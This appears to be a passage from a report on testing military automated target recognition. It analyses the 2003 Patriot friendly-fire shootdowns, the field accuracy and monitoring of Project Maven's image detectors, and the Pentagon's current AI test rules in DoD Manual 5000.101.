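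According to those sources, the screens showed a ballistic missile launched from inside Iraq and about to land on the battery. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and the battalion's control center also showed it. With seconds left, an officer there ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers caused it to fire two missiles. Hawley believes the officer meant only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. The crew could have checked the track's speed to tell whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft, but the battery fired before anyone did.

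Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18 in White's flight. Its screen had labeled that aircraft first as unknown and then as a ballistic missile. This crew was farther away and had more time. Riggs's sources said the crew had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

It is still unclear what the first battery was tracking. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the military investigation concluded that two batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary did not explain the mistake. Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a track where there was no object. The Patriot missile then switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

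The two explanations require different fixes. Tighter classification rules might stop the software from labeling an aircraft a missile, but a false track with a missile's speed and path would still satisfy them. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

### Which causes were already known

The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but its public summary lists three shortfalls: poor identification equipment, weak links between air defense systems, and a way of operating Patriot that did not suit the war. The British findings and the reports of false tracks bring the number of causes to five. Earlier tests or experience had exposed at least four of the five.

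| Cause | Role in 2003 | What people knew or could have found earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | An ordinary descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile | The public inquiries mention no earlier finding, but a test with normal return flights could have shown it |
| False tracks | May explain the F/A-18's loss | Patriots fired at phantom targets in 1991, and crews saw false tracks again before the invasion |
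| IFF equipment | The Tornado did not reply | Many exercises had shown poor performance |
| Links between units | The Tornado's battery lacked a wider view of the airspace | Joint tests had found communications problems in the early 1990s |
| Training and doctrine | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, and similar incidents had occurred in operational tests |

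Identification equipment is the clearest case of a known fault that nobody fixed. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Government Executive described an Army briefing that reported the same problem in earlier exercises and tests in the region, where too few aircraft had been positively identified. Some transponders had jammed because they received too many challenges at once.

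An unreliable transponder system is especially dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio that the Defense Science Board rounded to 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, there will be 40 silent friendly flights for every enemy missile, and if 10% fail, there will be 400. Nearly all the evidence that a silent track is hostile then has to come from its flight path, and the British inquiry found that the flight-path criteria were too broad.

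The communications problems were also old. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defense units tried to tell friend from foe. In 1995, he reported that the services used different message formats and different methods for matching tracks from several sensors. A test could have measured how crews performed without their communications equipment, though no test could have predicted that one battery's equipment would still be in transit when the war began.

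False tracks were an even older problem. According to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, an Army official acknowledged in 1992 that signals from US equipment had caused Patriots to fire at phantom targets during the 1991 Gulf War. Before the 2003 invasion, Riggs saw false missiles appear on screens in Kuwait, and he quoted an Army report that said a battery in Jordan had also had the problem. In Kuwait, a contractor's employee once ran into the battalion's operations center shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

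A Patriot battery may have fired at a false track before the first shootdown. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a battle log from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, in which a battery automatically engaged a nonexistent target. The missile launched before the crew could override the system. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), found that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not shared information about such anomalies, and that Patriot soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into the system at startup and how those data affected the air battle.

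### What the operational test covered

PAC-3, the newest version of Patriot, completed an eight-month operational test in September 2002, six months before the war. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged the system effective against a limited set of threats. Much of the evidence came from a simulator that fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. Testers could examine only one battery at a time because there was only one such simulator, according to the office's entry for fiscal year 2004, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*.

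That limit mattered because several of the failures involved more than one unit. A test of a single battery cannot show how a battalion responds when several screens display the same false missile or when an officer at headquarters gives an ambiguous order. After the war, the office recommended one or two more simulators, along with tests during joint exercises with many different aircraft. A year later, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* repeated both recommendations and specified that the simulated traffic should include friendly aircraft.

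Even a much larger test could not have measured the rate of shootdowns directly. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed more than 60,000 friendly flights without a loss to show that the rate was lower than that. But they could have measured the more frequent events that led to the losses, such as unanswered IFF challenges, false tracks per day and the share of false tracks that crews rejected. They could also have run recorded flights of returning aircraft through the software to see how many it classified as missiles.

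No prewar test could have exposed the problem with the launcher order that led to the F/A-18's loss, because commanders introduced the standby procedure during the war. They meant it as a safeguard, but it failed less than two weeks later. Once the procedure existed, a short rehearsal might have revealed the confusion between preparing to fire and firing.

Some test findings did lead to repairs. In testing, PAC-3 failed to fire two missiles in quick succession at one target, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*. Engineers traced an early failure to software and corrected it, and in the war the system used this method successfully against two ballistic missiles. Repairing IFF may have taken so much longer partly because it required work on aircraft and ground equipment belonging to several services and allied countries, whereas this fault was in Patriot's own software.

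### Hawley on trust and training

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Early studies he took part in supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because its rules could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

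During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to direct each step of an interception. By Hawley's account, the Army came home overconfident, began to rely on automatic mode, and then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He set out the dangers in a 1992 paper, which had little effect. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

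Hawley mainly argues that automation makes operators' jobs harder, because they must watch a system that is nearly always right and step in quickly when it is wrong. An Army general described the work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at staying alert in such conditions, and operators who rarely make decisions lose the skill to make them. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with a person at the controls.

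The inquiries support much of this. The British Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. According to the Army briefing, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. Hawley adds that training rewarded crews for completing set drills.

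Some crews did overrule the system. One battery spared the second F/A-18. According to Riggs, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw fifteen supposed ballistic missiles at once the next day. It had lost contact with its control center and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and held back. This fits Hawley's view that operators should learn from experience when to trust a system. The time available also seems to matter a great deal. The Tornado would probably have been relabeled if the Patriot crew had waited a little longer, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

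An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, reasoning that he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. The finding that soldiers broke launch procedures does not necessarily contradict him, because training and command pressure can lead people to break a written rule.

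Hawley and the Defense Science Board differ somewhat on the remedy. The Board wanted displays, software and training that gave operators more involvement and control. Hawley also wanted better training, but he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all. He does not oppose automation, since a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who checked every track. He also acknowledges that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but weak at predicting when or how many, so when he gave his warning in 1992, he could not have told a commander how many aircraft would be lost in automatic mode.

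### Real missiles, and changes after the war

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Board judged the ninth a probable success. No attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counted all nine as destroyed.

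Critics thought this record made the system look better than it was. In *Patriot hype patriot reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out that an Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches. But Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quoted a military spokeswoman as saying that Patriot crews had left six missiles alone because of where they were going to land, so those six do not count as misses. Samson made two stronger objections in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003). The ballistic missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and Patriot failed to stop low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles.

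Nine successes in a row are also consistent with a miss rate as high as 28%, and they don't measure false alarms. Hawley counts 11 engagements of supposed missiles, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. Including the launch recorded in the battle log would raise that share to one in four.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept, so the restriction was never tested during an attack, when it would have done the most harm.

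Later changes addressed several of the causes. The Army added satellite radios at battalion level and new software to classify objects and match tracks from different sensors. Hawley reports that the Army also added checks before launch and used situations like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's labels. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

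In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

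## Project Maven and image detectors in the field

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, was the first large US military program to field detectors based on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Patriot, by contrast, had classified radar tracks by criteria that engineers set. Maven began with drone video. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that experts had advised the Defense Department to pick a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Drone video seemed to fit. A team of analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

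Maven's stakes did not stay low, and its leaders may never have intended them to. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that they meant from the start to speed up targeting. Targeting may require a better detector than counting cars does.

For the first training sets, people labeled more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The video came from ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones. Allen wrote that the sets had to be large to cover differences in altitude, resolution, viewing angle and the number of objects in view. He did not say how many flights or places the images came from. That matters more than the total number of images because consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

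Analysts familiar with drone video from the campaign against ISIS tried early versions and told the developers what was wrong. This is a good way to find faults quickly, but it does not measure how often a detector is right. Allen mentions no separate team, like MSTAR's evaluators, that scored the software on withheld images. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, about six months after the project received funding, and Allen called the project an incredible success that month.

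### From Somalia to Ukraine

Special operations troops in Somalia, among the first users, found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book. Manson explained why in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged every frame of video separately, so the label on an object flickered on and off. It also labeled everything in view, which distracted the analysts. Some labels were absurd, such as clouds marked as school buses.

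The flickering shows how a score can depend on what testers count. A detector that finds a man in 21 of the 30 frames in each second of video scores 70% when testers count frames. An analyst watching the video would almost certainly notice the man, but would also see the detection drop out as many as nine times a second.

Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts and adjust the software with them. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob that might cover a weapon on his shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

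Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Nearly two years after the first deployment, General Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people (Weisgerber, *The US Military’s AI Can’t Find Targets On Its Own*). Keeping the software up to date was also difficult. Google had supplied some of the algorithms used in Afghanistan but let its contract lapse in 2019 after its employees protested. Another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

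In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven on satellite images to find targets for artillery. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a trial in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an early exercise with an inflatable tank in the open. These were reasonable first trials of the whole chain from image to launcher, but a single tank in the open is about the easiest target for a detector to find.

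The corps then repeated the exercises with new software roughly every 90 days. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the program hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously, and sometimes gave the same task to several developers to see whose algorithm did best. It does not include MORSE's scores.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed the limits of the training images. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered new satellite images, asked technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The column supplied many examples at once, but on the same few roads in the same weather. The models later also had trouble with tanks whose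 turrets had been blown off. Over 2021 and 2022, the program cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If it chose them by their scores on one set of images, those scores were probably too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 versions looks better than it is.

By May 2022, the corps was regularly passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it passed 267.

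### The public accuracy figures

The Pentagon has not published a full test of a Maven detector. The public figures come from the press and Manson's book, and they measure different things.

| Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
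| Tanks, several kinds of imagery, published 2024 | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | Bloomberg, quoted by the Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow, published 2024 | Maven about 30% | Bloomberg, quoted by the Kyiv Independent |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square km | *Point, click, destroy* |

The tank figures are the most widely quoted, and descriptions of them have become less precise with repetition. In 2026, Air Force Times presented them as Maven's accuracy in identifying "objects", with a drop below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It credited them to Pentagon data in Bloomberg's 2024 report. By 2026, the figures were at least two years old and the software had changed many times.

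Even in their original form, they leave out much of what a tester would want to know, including the number of tanks, how long the soldiers had to look, and the number of false alarms, the measure on which people and the Army's infrared recognizers had differed most.

The detector's worse performance in snow has at least two possible causes. The training images may have contained too little snow, in which case more snowy images would help. Or snow may hide the tanks, in which case people would miss them too. The soldiers' score in snow would help distinguish between these explanations.

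The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is similar to what Shaya found when radar recognizers moved to new scenes. *Point, click, destroy* attributes the drop in the Philippines to the background, since people there stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. That is plausible, but vegetation can also hide part of a person, and clothing and cameras may have differed.

Ten incorrect detections per square km is a high rate. The radar recognizers of 2005 produced about one per square km when they found 90% of targets, though the comparison is rough because the sensors differed and Maven may have been looking for many more kinds of object. At Maven's rate, nearly every report in a wide search for rare targets would be false. But the corps often had a good idea of where to look. In a square km known to hold ten Russian vehicles, a detector that found 60% of them would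 make six correct reports and ten false ones, so 38% of its reports would be right.

### The case for an imperfect detector

Maven's defenders argue that it should be compared with what analysts get through in practice, and that analysts never look at most of the imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts.

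If analysts can look at 5% of the images of an area and recognize 84% of the tanks in them, they will find about 4% of all the tanks. If a detector searches every image and marks 60% of the tanks, and the analysts confirm 84% of those, they will find about 50%. By this calculation, a detector that is worse than a person at judging a single image helps the analysts find twelve times as many tanks. If the detector marked only 30% of the tanks, the rate reported for snow, they would still find about 25%.

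This works only if the analysts have time to check the detector's false reports. In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military, said the agency received millions of detections a day. At five seconds each, checking one million would take about 1,400 hours, or 174 eight-hour shifts. NGA uses additional software to sift the detections.

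People also get tired. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that analysts who stare at a screen for 16 hours miss things, and that Maven began as a way to direct their attention (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which Maven could have saved a life. Just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, but it had taken the analyst 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. One video shows that the software can help, but not how often it would miss someone an analyst would see.

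Probasco reports a much larger gain in efficiency. With about 20 people, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Most of the gain probably came from Maven Smart System, the platform where users see Maven's detections on a map alongside other intelligence, choose a weapon and pass on a request to strike. Before that, staff moved information between systems by hand. Probasco does not say how many of the chosen targets were correct.

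The platform lets analysts reject the detector's labels, and human review should catch many of its mistakes, but how well this works depends on the pace. One officer told Manson that he accepted the software's output in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) summarized her view that faster targeting, which language models have since sped up further, is quietly eroding the ability to cross-check.

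The defenders' other strong argument is that models can be updated rapidly. During one exercise, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers working with them improved it. A traditional weapons program might have taken years to do so. But retraining a model overnight leaves little time to test it on withheld images, and a model that has improved on snow may have become worse on something else. In Ukraine, the choice was between a lightly tested new model and an old one known to work badly, so using the new one was reasonable. Testers could still have kept a small set of older images and checked each new version against them in minutes.

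### Ninety percent confident and 25% right

Analysts are more likely to catch mistakes if the software indicates when it is unsure. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognizer that gave no such indication, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

The recognizer performed well on its first task, finding one surface-to-surface missile that the sensor viewed at a slant. The testers then gave it several missiles to find using a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the recognizer was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

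The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which of them caused the failure. Changing the angle alone can greatly reduce performance, as it did in Shaya's radar experiments. To separate the causes, the Air Force could have pointed the first sensor at a single missile from overhead, then changed the sensor and the number of missiles one at a time.

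Simpson did not give the number of images or an exact score for the first sensor. He also did not say whether 25% was the share of missiles that the software found or the share of its reports that were right. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One's earlier article described a test of an experimental program and did not mention any operational use.

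As Simpson said, the false confidence was more dangerous than the low accuracy. Suppose an armed force tells its analysts to double-check any report with a confidence below 80%. If the software gives every report a confidence of 90%, the analysts will double-check none of them, and 75 of every 100 will be wrong.

Rare targets can also make a stated confidence too high. If the developers had assumed that half of all objects were missiles, rarity alone would explain the gap only if about one object in 28 was actually a missile. Simpson's explanation, that the training images did not match the new view, requires no such assumption. If that explanation is right, adjusting the confidence for the number of targets would not have fixed the overconfidence.

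A much simpler precaution might have worked. The operators knew which sensor they were using and where it was pointing, so the software could have compared both with its training data and warned them of any mismatch before it examined any images.

### Monitoring a detector in use

That warning is one part of monitoring, which means checking whether a detector still works after its users have taken it somewhere new. First, someone has to save each image and record the sensor, the viewing angle, the place and time, the model version, every detection with its score, and what the analyst did about it. If the version is missing, an investigator can't tell whether retraining fixed an error or caused it.

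Maven Smart System probably keeps much of this. People told Manson that every piece of data in it is tagged and that investigators could trace it through the system. She reports this as a claim, and it does not show that anyone saves the images in which the detector found nothing. Some military equipment saves far less. When Maven's developers looked for data to detect submarines, they found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft erased their hard drives after every mission.

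The records then have to be compared with what was actually there, which may not be known for weeks, if ever. Analysts' decisions are available at once, but the software can influence them. Suppose that 60 of 100 detections are right and that hurried analysts accept all of those, along with half of the 40 wrong ones. The detector will then appear to be 80% accurate. A second team that reviews a random sample without seeing the first answers would give a better estimate. The sample should include images with no detections, since the detector may have missed a tank in them. Maven Smart System also stores damage assessments made after strikes. These may settle what an object was, but they cover only the objects that someone chose to attack.

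Users can detect a large fall in accuracy with only a few checks. Suppose a detector should be right 70% of the time, and its users agree to stop using it if four or fewer of ten checked detections are right. A detector that is still right 70% of the time would fail this test about 5% of the time, and one that had dropped to 30% would fail it 85% of the time. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% with similar reliability takes about 140 checks. Each checked detection must be of a different object.

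Because users find out late whether the detections were right, they also need an alarm for unfamiliar data, which works without knowing the right answers. The simplest kind compares the sensor, angle and region with those in the training set. Another responds to sudden changes in the images, such as their average brightness, or in the number of detections per square km. Snow would probably change both. A third measures how far the network's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers, is from those of the training images. None of these alarms shows whether the detector is wrong. A tank without its turret might not look unusual enough to trigger one, while a harmless change of camera settings might trigger one every day until users turned it off.

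The public accounts of Maven do not mention an automatic alarm of this kind. Instead, soldiers noticed problems themselves, as they did when the weather changed. False alarms are easier to notice than misses because they appear on the screen. A detector that misses tanks in snow produces fewer reports, and its users could easily conclude that there are fewer tanks.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to withdraw a model, a rule for when to do it, and another way to do the work in the meantime. Probasco found that operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall, and that the program dropped developers whose work was not good enough. But she describes no fixed threshold for withdrawing a model, and a user in a hurry may keep a bad detector running because it is the only one available. In 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general praised how the Maven team had managed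 its contracts and urged it to document its processes more thoroughly.

### Accreditation, and Maven in 2026

NGA took over producing Maven's vision models after the Pentagon divided the program in 2022. The models need a great deal of labeled imagery, and in 2024 the agency announced a competition for labeling work worth about $700 million, according to Federal News Network (2024). The models also have to detect small objects. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a target typically fills about 0.02% of a satellite image, while a face fills 80% of the image from an airport passport camera. In a satellite image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, such a target would cover a patch about 14 pixels on a side.

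The agency also started a pilot program to accredit image models. Accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). Evaluating procedures helps with software that changes every few months, because a sound procedure can cover many versions. But a commander in the Philippines would still need to know how the current version performs over jungle.

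Whitworth announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that by May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them used in its Maven program. The agency had also set criteria for a model card, a standard summary that accompanies a model. He published no scores for either model. He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but he measured progress by how quickly the models processed images. Their delay had fallen by 80% in a year. A reduction of that size, such as from ten seconds to two, is useful against a moving launcher but doesn't show how often the models make errors.

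Maven by then had 20,000 active users. Palantir, which supplies Maven Smart System, claimed that the number had doubled every six months, and CSIS used that claim to estimate about 80,000 users in 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform supported the US campaign against Iran that year, and that in September the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

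On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a program of record, with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote in his memo that this would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". He also moved oversight and day-to-day administration of the platform from NGA to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. It is unclear what the order means for the detectors. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as written, it seemed to leave NGA's own Maven program unchanged, but that she intended to check (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). NGA referred questions about the transfer to the Pentagon, which declined to answer them.

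## Present rules for testing military AI

When Feinberg promised rigorous testing for Maven Smart System in March 2026, the Pentagon already had written rules for testing AI, most of them less than two years old. A briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, distinguishes instructions and manuals, which set out what testers must do, from guidebooks, which describe how to do it.

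### Which documents apply

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely. One of its purposes is to make failures less likely and less serious. Its procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographic limit, lets someone stop it and resists enemy manipulation, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

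The most detailed binding rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether or not they are weapons. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, as Maven's detectors do. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, but in automatic mode it still seems to meet the manual's definition of an autonomous system, because it can fire without an operator's approval. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which issued the manual, intends to add them once test procedures mature.

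In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The second covers systems that act physically in the world, but not decision aids that only inform a person. According to its introduction, it is not a directive.

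An image detector that draws boxes on an analyst's screen is therefore outside the second guidebook. It may also be outside Directive 3000.09, because it is not obviously a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. For now, the main binding test rules for such a detector are in the manual.

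The January 2023 version of the directive is probably still in force, but it may soon change. It was the latest version as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The manual is probably still in force too, since DOT&E's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still listed it in March 2026.

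### What the manual requires

The manual covers all the main precautions that earlier testers of target recognition learned to take, but it leaves many of the details to each program.

| Practice | What the manual requires | Limit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions | Define them and explain the expected performance across all of them | No rule on how finely to divide them |
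| Withheld test data | Keep an independent set that developers never see | No limit on how often testers can reuse it |
| Independent evaluators | Separate test organizations run the operational tests | DOT&E approves plans only for programs on its oversight list |
| Tests outside training conditions | Include examples unlike the training data | No minimum difference |
| Tests with real users | Measure workload, understanding and reactions to surprises | No set number of users or pace of work |
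| Retesting after updates | State in advance what will trigger a new test | Each program chooses its own triggers |
| Monitoring in use | Detect changes in incoming data, and support alerts and fallback modes | No fixed point at which to withdraw a model |

The manual also sets no passing score. That is reasonable, since an error rate that is acceptable for counting trucks may be far too high for choosing targets. But it means a program can follow every rule and still run a weak test.

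Program plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the probability of detection. Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, so a test set with too many targets makes precision look higher than it will be in use. Accuracy can mislead even more. If one object in a hundred is a target, software that never reports a target will be 99% accurate. Programs can add other measures. False alarms per square km would be a sensible one for a detector that searches wide areas.

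### Withheld data and unfamiliar conditions

The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and adjust its settings with the second. They share the third with the testers, so both measure the model the same way. Only the testers see the fourth, the independent set, which must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data.

The independent set also can't have any "instance" in common with the other three, but the manual doesn't define an instance. If the word means an image, the standard MSTAR test would satisfy this rule, because none of its test images are in the training set. But both sets show the same 14 vehicles on the same patches of ground, so the test would break the rule if an instance means a vehicle or a location. It should also fail the separate requirement for unfamiliar examples, unless a lenient tester decided that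 a two-degree change in viewing angle made the examples unfamiliar enough. The manual suggests measuring how similar the test and training data are, but only as one example of how to judge whether a test is adequate.

Independent test data can also be synthetic, which is useful for situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage. But Camus and colleagues' recognizers made only about half as many errors on simulated radar images as on real ones. The manual partly protects against misleading simulated results by requiring test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and requiring testers to show that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use.

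The manual also lets developers keep retraining a model until it reaches the required performance. If they use the shared test set to decide when to stop, the final score will be too high. The independent set corrects for this only until developers start adjusting the model in response to scores on that set. The manual suggests expanding the independent set over time, which helps if the new images show new places and vehicles.

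The testers come from separate organizations, such as the operational test agencies of the military services. MSTAR also separated its evaluators from the contractors, although both worked for the same laboratory's program. Under the manual, the program manager, who is responsible for developing the system, works with the testers to appoint a "trusted agent" who helps build and maintain the test data. The manager therefore has some influence over how the independent set is made, even though the testers hold it.

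Testers are entitled to much more information than outsiders usually get. Program managers must arrange access to the training data, the trained model and its technical specifications, and test organizations help write these terms into contracts. With this access, a tester could check whether all the images of one vehicle came from the same field, or train a second model on the background alone.

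### Conditions and users

The manual requires expected performance to be justified across the "full" range of operations, but testers can't try every combination of conditions. Even the modest MSTAR-style plan described earlier had 21,600 combinations, from 10 vehicle types, 36 viewing directions, 4 depression angles, 3 configurations and 5 backgrounds.

One method the manual names is combinatorial testing, which looks for failures caused by conditions that interact. A common version tests every pair of settings at least once. For the MSTAR-style plan, that takes only 360 cases, one for each combination of vehicle type and viewing direction. One way to cover every pair is to number the types from 0 to 9 and the directions from 0 to 35, then add the two numbers for each case. The remainders after dividing the sum by 4, 3 and 5 select the depression angle, configuration and background, respectively.

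Those 360 cases would pair every vehicle with every background, and every configuration with every depression angle. They could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, such as a T-72 with fuel drums seen from a steep angle. The method is best for finding conditions that need more testing.

The manual's rules on users are among its most useful. Testers must measure how much work the system can handle and how well users can predict what it will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They must also find out whether users notice unexpected behavior and react in time. The Air Force's 1993 trial with the F-16 could not have met the last requirement, because pilots had orders to follow the recognizer's recommendations. The JSTARS study would not have satisfied the rules either, because it asked its four operators for opinions but did not count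 mistakes.

These things are hard to measure well. The guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures for teams of people and machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. A test could show, for example, that analysts catch most errors when they have two minutes per image. That result would be little help in predicting how many errors an officer would catch when accepting one detection after another in quick succession. A more informative test would run at the pace expected in combat and secretly include known errors, much as cleanup managers bury inert shells.

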